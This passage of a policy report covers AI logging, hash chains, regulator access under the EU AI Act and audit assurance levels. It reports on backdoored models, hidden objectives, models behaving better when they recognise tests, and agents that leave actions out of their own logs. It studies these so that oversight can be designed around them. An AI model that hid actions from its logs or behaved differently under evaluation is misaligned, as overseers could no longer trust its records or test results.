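Two of the unfinished standards deal with logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes the international draft as a set of common requirements and an information model for recording events. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers how to choose which events to log, when to reconsider that choice, and how to store and protect the logs. It relies on the international standard and on another unfinished standard for risk management, so a delay to either could delay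 it too. In late September, Zhao found the international standard at the final-draft stage and the European one awaiting approval. The Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models.

### Making a log tamper-evident

A company that keeps its own log can edit it after an accident, but building the log as a hash chain makes such edits hard to hide. A hash is a number that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data changes the number. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, builds its log roughly as follows.

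1. The system writes each event as a new entry with the next number in sequence.
2. It calculates a hash from the entry's content, its number and the hash of the entry before.
3. It stores the result with the entry, so that every hash depends on all the earlier entries.
4. From time to time the company lodges the latest hash with an outsider.
5. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain and compares the last hash with the lodged one.

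In a toy version, the company starts from zero and calculates each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the applicant's score and keeping the last two digits. After the third applicant, it lodges the hash 75. Later, someone at the company changes the second applicant's score from 38 to 58 to hide how badly the system treated her.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Altered score | Recalculated hash |
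| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 38 | 72 | 58 | 92 |
| 3 | 71 | 75 | 71 | 15 |

If the forger changes only the score, the auditor calculates 92 for the second entry, but the log shows 72. If the forger also replaces 72 with 92, the third entry no longer matches. If the forger recalculates everything, the log is consistent but ends in 15, and the outsider still has 75. With only two digits, a forger could quickly find other scores that make the log end in 75. *aiAuthZ* uses SHA-256, a standard function whose output has 256 binary digits, which makes that search infeasible in practice.

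The outsider is essential because someone with full control of the log can recalculate the entire chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several candidates, including timestamping services, public transparency logs and blockchains, and notes that an append-only log in the operator's own hands still requires everyone to trust the operator. The company lodges only the hash, so the CVs can stay where they are. A company that lodges a hash only once a day can still rewrite that day's entries before it does so. A regulator could act as the outsider at almost no cost, since a SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes and a year of daily hashes from one company would come to less than 12 kilobytes.

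A hash chain does not detect events that the system never logged. If the toy system had skipped the second applicant, the log would have had two entries, with the hashes 62 and 05. The company would have lodged 05, and every check would have passed. Sequence numbers don't help, because the system numbers the entries it writes, not the applicants it ranks. These checks also miss a false entry that the system writes at the time of the event.

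Zhao gives a short proof of this. Suppose two firms' agents write identical logs, but the first firm's log is complete and the second firm's agent also sent an email that it did not record. An auditor who sees only the logs must reach the same verdict on both, so a verdict that everything was in order would be wrong for the second firm. Signatures and hashes don't change this, since they are the same in both cases. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of the software that runs an agent. A hash chain over that software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

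The remedy is a second record that the system does not write. This could be the employer's count of applications received for the CV screener, or a gateway that all emails or web requests must pass through for an agent. In Zhao's invented firm, the gateway shows four emails with attachments and the agent's log shows three. The proof also implies that a company's claim is easier to refute than to confirm. If the approval records are complete, one unapproved email refutes the claim that a person approved every email. To confirm that claim, an auditor needs a record that is certain to include every email.

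### Storage and sampling

Logs for a system like the CV screener are cheap to store. Each entry would hold the score, version, time and a compact form of the CV. If the system makes a million decisions a day and each entry takes up 2 kilobytes, the log grows by 2 gigabytes a day, or 366 gigabytes over six months (183 days), which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Scanned documents would take more space.

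The agent's records are far larger, but their size depends on what the developer stores. Suppose, again with invented figures, that customers give the agent a million tasks a day, each task takes 300 steps, and the model reads 400 kilobytes of text at every step. Most of that text is repeated from the previous step. Storing all of it would take 120 megabytes per task and about 22 petabytes (22 million gigabytes) over six months. Storing only the new text, say 8 kilobytes per step, would take 2.4 megabytes per task and about 439 terabytes over six months. At €0.02 per gigabyte per month, the full six-month archive would cost about €439,000 a month with all the text or €8,800 with only the new text, compared with about €7 for the CV screener. A large developer can afford any of these sums, but a small company that builds agents would need to store only the new text.

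Sampling reduces the volume further, and for some purposes it does little harm. If the CV screener kept complete records of 1% of its decisions, an investigator would still have 10,000 a day, enough to find a pattern of discrimination. But an applicant who wanted to challenge her own rejection would have only a 1% chance of finding a complete record of it. Sampling can also miss rare events. An agent would have to repeat a forbidden action 69 times before a 1% sample was more likely than not to include an example. It would be better to keep a short entry for every tool call, permission and approval, and to sample only the bulky text around them. The system should save everything when an alarm goes off.

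### Privacy, trade secrets and who holds the log

Six months of CVs contain a lot of information about people's health, families and finances. EU data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may alter. The design in *aiAuthZ* avoids much of this conflict. It encrypts the sensitive content of each entry and calculates the chain from a hash of that content together with the decision. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the entry and logs the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and confirm that a decision took place and what it was. Content that is easy to guess, such as a test score, needs more protection, because anyone can hash every possible score and see which one matches. Designers can prevent this by mixing a secret random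 number into each hash and destroying that number along with the content.

But an investigator who wants to know whether the CV screener disadvantages parents must know which applicants are parents. If the company removes every sign of parental leave from its log to protect applicants' privacy, it also hides any discrimination against parents. A reasonable compromise is to keep such details separate from the main log and open them only for specific checks.

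Companies also worry about trade secrets. Logs can reveal a developer's hidden instructions to its model, and an agent's log may contain even more of its customers' secrets, such as contracts or unreleased software. The risk of exposure is a good reason to restrict who can read the records, but a weak reason not to keep them. A lodged hash also helps here, because it commits the company to a particular version of the log without disclosing any of it.

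Each possible holder of the log has drawbacks. The provider understands it best but also has the strongest motive to delete entries that reflect badly on it. A deployer may lack both the skills and the storage to keep it. A regulator that held everyone's logs would have millions of CVs and private messages, which would attract hackers. It is probably best for the provider and deployer each to keep their own records and for an outside party to keep the hashes.

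In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma gives a practical reason for deployers to keep evidence about incidents at their suppliers. An attacker published 84 malicious versions of software packages from TanStack, an open-source library. OpenAI disclosed that the attack had affected two employees' devices and said it had found no evidence of harm to customer data. Sharma argues that such a statement describes the supplier's computers, so a deployer still has to establish what happened on its own systems.

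A law should also specify what happens when records are missing. In one of Zhao's examples, the authorisation server's log for the relevant hour is lost during a storage migration. Zhao would treat the loss as a failure in its own right but leave open whether the agent broke the policy. That is fair to a company that lost its logs by accident. Legislators might still want heavy fines for missing logs, because otherwise a company with something to hide would be better off losing its logs than producing them.

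### Identifying agents

An agent that works through a customer's account can look exactly like the customer to an outside website. Zhao's firm has this problem with its fourth email because the gateway recorded only the account, which a person might also have used. Zhao cites South and colleagues (2025), who argue that agents should carry credentials that let others verify who authorised them.

Under a September 2026 working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, an AI agent would obtain its permissions from an authorisation server, and its operator would have to keep tamper-evident audit records. The draft sets seven minimum fields for these records. Zhao notes that the fields include the action the agent requested but omit details such as the recipient of an email, which the security organisation OWASP wants operators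 to log. *AUDITA* mentions another IETF draft that maps hash-chained agent records to the AI Act's logging article. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a similar tamper-evident trail for agents that use tools over long tasks, with hashes on a blockchain. None of these proposals creates a legal duty.

A criminal can run an agent without an identifier, and websites that turned away unidentified visitors would also exclude people who prefer to remain anonymous. An agent that steals someone's password will appear under the victim's name. It is therefore safer to have a gateway outside the agent's control attach the identifier to all the agent's traffic. If OpenAI's test agents had been able to reach the internet only through such a gateway, Hugging Face might have known in July whom to contact.

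### Logs as early warning

Investigators can use a log to explain harm months later if its entries are complete, kept long enough and protected against tampering. To prevent harm, someone has to read the log while the system is running. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review when a system misbehaves. A monitor may need only a few fields, but it needs them within seconds if an agent is about to delete a database.

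The CV screener allows more time, but the warning may be visible only to the provider. Suppose that one applicant in ten has taken parental leave, and that only 20% of them reach a human recruiter, compared with the normal 30%. An employer with 200 applicants would expect 6 of the 20 who took leave to get through but would see 4, which could easily be chance. The provider, with a million applicants a day, would expect 30,000 of 100,000 but would see 20,000. Article 26 requires a deployer to inform the provider and the authority and stop using the system if it has reason to believe the system may be dangerous, but no single employer in this example would have such a reason.

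*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that developers now commonly monitor agents with another language model, which reads an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. False alarms are the main practical difficulty. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of a million daily tasks, people would have 10,000 false alarms to review every day and would soon stop looking closely. A stricter threshold for flagging tasks would reduce this work, but the monitor would miss more real cases.

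A correct alarm is useless if it reaches the wrong people, as OpenAI's early warnings about the message board did in May. A logging rule should therefore require the company to name who receives the alarms and who may stop the system.

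## Giving regulators and auditors access

Officials can use an AI system's logs only if they have the right to read them, and they can settle many questions about the system only by testing it. Outsiders can find more faults when they have more access. But deep access also exposes trade secrets and could help thieves steal a leading model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Legislators therefore have to decide who may see what, and under which precautions.

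### Four grades of access

An auditor with *black-box* access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, as a customer does. *Grey-box* access adds part of what lies behind the outputs, such as the probabilities that a model gives to different words, or a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. *White-box* access covers the code and the weights, so the auditor can examine the model's internal calculations, change them or train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) uses the term *outside-the-box* for access to documents, data and staff, which can accompany any of the other three.

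| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Does the CV screener score two nearly identical CVs differently? | Why does it do so? Does it have rare faults or secret triggers? |
| Grey-box | What could the agent do for someone who got past its safeguards? | Would a little more training bring out further abilities? |
| White-box | Did the developer remove a dangerous ability or only hide it? | What did the developer know, and when? |
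| Documents, data and staff | How did the developer train and test the model, and who saw the warnings? | Does the model really behave as the documents describe? |

Regulators can answer some important questions by querying a system, without access to its weights. For example, an official could repeat the parental-leave test on 1,000 pairs of CVs, with and without the gap.

Queries are much weaker evidence that a system never fails than that it can fail. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random tests all go well is *(1 − p)ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about *3/n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An agent that carries out a million tasks a day could still fail about 300 times daily. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it is too optimistic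 if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

Grey-box access, which shows auditors a model's probabilities as well as its outputs, can shorten the search for rare harmful actions. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of issuing a destructive command at a certain step, auditors who see only its outputs need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. With the probabilities, they can calculate the risk from a single attempt if they know which command to look for.

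### Whether queries are enough

When most outside audits of leading models relied on queries alone, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with access to the weights can do more. They can calculate which inputs trigger harmful behaviour instead of guessing, look for the causes of a behaviour inside the model, and retrain the model to reveal hidden behaviour. Casper and colleagues also wanted every audit report to state what access the auditors had, since finding no problems through queries is weaker evidence than finding none with access to the weights.

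Cryptography supports part of their case. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that a malicious developer could make a model misbehave only on inputs that carry a secret signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor could not find even one such input with any feasible number of queries. For some simple kinds of model, they also built backdoors that an auditor could not detect even with the weights, so white-box access does not guarantee detection either.

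Later experiments tested the argument on language models. In one, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. That fits the argument well, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

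*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) studied models from which developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. Sixteen steps of further training undid the leading removal methods. An auditor limited to queries could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. White-box access can also help with models that recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising them, according to Anthropic's system card (2025).

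Evidence is mixed on how much access to a model's weights helps auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) planted bad behaviours in 56 models and had an automated investigator search for them with different tools. The investigator did best with tools that only needed to query the models, although some tools that looked inside them helped. The value of access to weights therefore depends on the methods for analysing them. An authority should still have the right to demand weights, because it can't know in advance which questions an investigation will raise, but it needn't start by demanding them.

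### What national authorities can see

*Article 74* of the amended AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authorities need it for their work. This can include remote access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

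Source code has more protection. The authority must give reasons for requesting it and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the legal requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

Suppose a national authority investigates the CV screener once the high-risk rules apply to it. Officials could read the company's test reports, check whether the training data came from employers who had turned parents away, and submit their pairs of CVs. The EU's general market surveillance law also lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely. Otherwise, a company could show inspectors a better version than the one its customers use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test.

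If all this left the cause unclear, the authority could ask for the source code. But the code of a modern screener may differ little from a competitor's, while the bias lies in the weights, which encode what the model learned from past hiring decisions. Article 74 does not mention weights. The authority could argue that its general right to technical information about a product covers them, but an explicit right would be better.

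Access is harder to get if the software company built its screener on another firm's general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority that has made all appropriate efforts to get information about such a model and failed can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. The national authority doesn't have to deal with the model's developer on its own, but it depends on the AI Office to judge which information is relevant.

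### Access for fundamental-rights bodies

A rejected applicant may well complain to an equality body instead of a market surveillance authority. Under the original Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights could directly request documentation on the high-risk uses in Annex III. Under the amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, they must go through the market surveillance authority, which must provide the information "without undue delay" and obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary.

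The new version is broader because it covers information as well as documentation and no longer mentions only Annex III. The bodies also keep whatever powers they have under other laws. However, an equality body now has to wait for a second authority, which may have other priorities, and the Article sets no deadline in days. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a breach has occurred, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system and can take a close part in it, but it cannot order a test itself.

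Before the text was final, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) asked in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* for changes to EU guidance on these powers, so that rights bodies could get documents promptly and understand them. It also wanted market surveillance authorities to draw on expertise in fundamental rights, and objected that the Act was being amended without an adequate impact assessment. The final Article requires accessible language and a machine-readable format, but an equality body with no technical staff may still struggle with a file of statistical tests.

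### Questions and evaluations for general-purpose models

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can start by demanding the documents that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must state the purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

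The AI Office can also test a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this, after the Office has consulted the board of member-state representatives, if the answers to its questions were insufficient to assess compliance or if it is investigating systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Office can investigate systemic risk without waiting for an unsatisfactory reply, which is useful when the danger is urgent. The dispute over the Act's scope for unreleased models applies to these powers too.

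Neither Article includes a right to enter a building or question staff. The AI Office has these rights only over the AI systems it supervises, including agents built on their developer's own model. *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Office's officials enter business premises, copy records, ask employees for explanations and seal rooms during an inspection. The Office can also order a company to preserve data. The premises must be in the EU, so officials could visit an American developer's office in Dublin but not its laboratory in San Francisco.

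This is a serious gap for investigations such as the one into the Hugging Face incident. One team at OpenAI saw early signs of trouble that managers elsewhere in the company didn't know about. Testing the model would not have revealed that, and a written answer drafted by lawyers might not have either. Legislators could close the gap by letting the AI Office interview model providers' employees by video, with fines for companies that obstruct the interviews.

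### The same access as employees

The Act leaves open what "access" to a model means in practice. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets this out in Article 2. Access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and can include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also include every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the wording doesn't limit access to that level.

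The Commission must specify the technical means and the deadline in its decision, and may set a minimum speed for the connection. Speed matters because an auditor looking for a one-in-a-million failure needs about three million queries, which would take 35 days at one query a second and a little over eight hours at 100 a second. The provider must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

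The Commission may require a provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions could train the model to pass them, and the next evaluation would mostly measure the effect of that training. But companies also use access logs to detect someone copying a model's weights. The best arrangement would probably hide the questions and answers from the developer but leave its alarms for large outgoing transfers on. The Commission could keep the full record and give the company a hash of it, so that either side could later prove what happened. The words "to the extent necessary" allow this arrangement but do not require it.

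Articles 3 and 4 deal with the outside experts who may carry out an evaluation for the Commission. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or by public procurement. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider

- ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider,
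- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission, and
- contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A ban would be simpler and harder to abuse, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for the companies that make them. The Commission therefore has to judge whether a small contract with a competitor matters. Experts must declare their interests, stay independent during the appointment and maintain adequate security. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

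The regulation has no waiting period after an evaluation, so an expert could join the company a month after testing its model. The rules are stricter for the outside lawyers and experts whom a company hires to read the Commission's full file in a fines case. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or one of its competitors in the three years after the investigation. A similar rule for evaluators would be easy to add.

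The Commission consulted on a draft of the implementing regulation between 12 March and 9 April 2026. In *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the law firm CMS noted how broad the access powers were and urged providers to prepare early. Uuk (2026), responding for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed the draft for strengthening the EU's ability to scrutinise models. His *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* made seven recommendations intended to secure rigorous, independent evaluations and effective enforcement. The final regulation kept the broad access powers and gave providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from at least 14 in the draft.

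### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the "most advanced" models received the questions. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies, but said the Commission had not written to some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

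The Commission asked developers how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing their models and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor how models are used after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

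Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is a little confusing because, in the rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", though any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91 makes no such distinction and requires the provider to supply the information. According to Euractiv, the Commission would follow an unanswered request with a second, and a company that ignored both would risk a fine.

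By late November the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked about the effects in the EU, the number of incidents, and the changes the companies had made to their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

These are sensible questions, but a company that has overlooked an incident will leave it out of its answer in good faith. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. An evaluation under Article 92 could check some of the answers. Checking the count of incidents would require the companies'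 logs, and preferably records that the agents could not have altered.

### Voluntary testing before release

Government institutes in Britain and the United States were testing frontier models with the developers' consent well before the EU had these powers. In August 2024 the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. AISI does similar work in Britain.

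AI companies can give government testers deep access to their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models without safeguards, prototypes of new safeguards and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined these flaws with another kind of attack could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

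Voluntary access may have made the exchange faster and more open than a demand backed by fines would have. But the company decides which models to share, for how long and how much access to give, and it can refuse altogether. In *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024), Politico reported that several leading developers had still not given the British institute access to models before release, months after a summit at which they had supported such testing. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill also has a reason to be tactful about what it publishes.

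The AI Office's powers are stronger but less routine. It needs one of the two grounds in Article 92 for each evaluation, and the Act does not require a government test before every release. Voluntary testing can therefore happen earlier, while engineers are still willing to change the model. The EU could use both, with voluntary tests as the normal practice and compulsory evaluations for companies that refuse or restrict them. The Act already lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before demanding access.

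### Protecting secrets

Developers fear that whatever an inspector sees may reach a competitor. Article 78 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the confidentiality ring, a method from competition law that allows only a few named people to read sensitive documents. These measures deter officials from leaking secrets through carelessness or greed, but they do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into an official's computer.

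That danger calls for physical and technical precautions. The simplest is a room on the developer's premises with computers that have no internet connection. Auditors leave their phones outside, and someone checks their notes before they leave. However, the room must not give the developer control over the audit, as it could if the developer's staff read every note and learned what the auditors suspect.

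A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The developer loads the model's weights and the auditors load their tests. Each side receives only the results they agreed on beforehand, which can keep the weights hidden from the auditors and the test questions hidden from the developer. The processor also signs a statement of which program it ran. An enclave suits a fixed set of tests better than an investigation in which auditors choose each experiment based on earlier results, and a flaw in the processor could still expose the weights and the tests.

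An authority can also split its team so that no one person could leave with both the model's weights and the knowledge of how to produce the next model. One group works with the model while another reads the training methods and interviews staff. The drawback is that the first group may miss a clue that the second would have understood.

The most serious objection is that access makes theft of the model's weights more likely, and nobody can recall stolen weights. If every place that stores the weights has a 1% chance a year of having them stolen, a second copy at the regulator's office roughly doubles the risk. This is a strong argument against giving the regulator a copy, but a much weaker one against letting a few inspectors work on the developer's own machines, which many employees already use.

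Limits on outgoing data reduce the risk further. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes. If the inspection room allows 10 megabytes of notes and results to leave each day, smuggling out the whole model would take about 110 years. The limit would not protect a training method that fits on one page, so such documents need the confidentiality ring more than the weights do.

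More limited access carries risks too. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that the final layer of two small OpenAI models could be recovered for under $20 by querying an interface that revealed information about probabilities. A model version without safeguards is dangerous even if its weights never leave the developer's servers, because anyone who stole an auditor's password could use the model to plan an attack. Accounts with access to such a version should work only from approved machines and shut down when the evaluation ends. The AI Office should also publish the security requirements for its evaluators, so that developers can check them before an inspection and have less reason to delay it.

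## Checking developers' claims through independent audits

Access to a model is little use without people who know how to test it and are free to report what they find. Few governments employ enough of these people, so several laws now require companies to hire outside auditors. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, using information the public cannot see. The main weakness of this arrangement, as in accounting, is that the company usually chooses and pays its own auditor.

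### From a claim to a finding

An audit starts with a claim that evidence could refute. "Our CV screener is fair" is too vague. "Our CV screener scores applicants the same whether or not they took parental leave" is more specific, but the auditor still has to define "the same". For example, the scores of two otherwise identical CVs might have to be within 2 points out of 100 in at least 99% of pairs. The auditor should set this threshold before testing, because a company with a bad result could otherwise argue that 5 points is a small difference.

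The auditor then collects evidence, such as the company's test reports and logs, and confirms that the version being audited is the one employers use. For the test, the auditor writes 1,000 new pairs of CVs, since the company may have tuned its product on the old ones. If the scores differ by more than 2 points in 60 pairs, only 94% of pairs meet the criterion, so the auditor finds that the claim is false for this version and these kinds of jobs.

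In the follow-up, the company can correct factual errors in the draft report and gets a deadline for repairing the screener. The auditor then tests the repaired version on another new set of pairs. If the company does nothing, someone with the power to act needs to know, so a law should say whom the auditor must tell.

Companies sometimes withhold evidence from auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Like fines for missing logs, this is meant to keep companies from benefiting when they withhold evidence.

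### What a clean test result is worth

As with an official's queries, an audit that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. After 3,000 independent tests of a chatbot without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. At ten million uses a day, there could still be up to about 10,000 failures a day.

The auditor would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the chatbot fails less than once a day. That may be affordable if the tests are short questions that a computer can mark. If they are tasks for an agent that cost €1 each to run, running them would cost €30 million, and checking the results would cost extra.

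A single failure in the 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If the developer repairs that fault and then passes all 3,000 tests, the limit doesn't return to 0.1%, because the developer has now fitted the model to those tests. The model would have to pass new tests to bring the limit back down.

The calculation also assumes that the public sees every result. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing an audit of 3,000 tests without a failure. A developer that could commission 14 such audits and publish only the best would have a better than even chance of a clean report. An authority can prevent this by having auditors register each audit before it begins.

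All these figures are too optimistic if a model behaves better when it detects a test. Auditors therefore also search deliberately for failures, as hackers would. This finds rare faults much faster than random testing, but it gives no estimate of how often they occur in ordinary use.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much time and access the auditor has and how willing the auditor is to take the company's word.

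| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; rules that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
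| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous work; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

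At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that customers get the model they examined. At AAL-3, they also compare the computing power the company has with what it says it used, since a large unexplained remainder could have gone to a secret training run. AAL-4 is for readers of the audit who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

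They recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI today, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but thought that with enough early investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

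The audit levels that were feasible in January can therefore catch carelessness much better than fraud. They are still useful, because carelessness was a large part of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who interviewed both the team that saw the first warnings and the managers might have found that the managers had never heard of them.

An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would probably have missed the problem, since the model mainly responsible was available only to OpenAI's staff. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and takes it to represent the whole company. They therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its in-house models, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

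Audit findings also go out of date. A developer can give an agent a new tool or relax a filter the day after an audit, without changing the model. The proposal is to examine slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically in between. Each report would state its assumptions and expire when they no longer held.

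Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain business from compulsory audits. That is a reason to be careful with their estimates of cost and readiness, but hardly a reason to reject the levels, which mostly describe what an audit cannot establish. A more basic problem is that an audit is only as good as the standard behind it. If the standard requires a company only to have a safety policy, even the high certainty of an AAL-4 audit would extend only to whether the policy exists.

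### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution audits of factories. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants with a high potential for pollution. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons and report to the state's pollution control board.

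The scheme had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

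Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the pollution board. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities to a new set of four rules, while the others went on hiring auditors as before.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
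2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, typically within two weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but standard audits cited only 7%.

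The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Better auditors do not seem to explain the drop, because some audit firms (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second) worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully when the plant was not their paying client.

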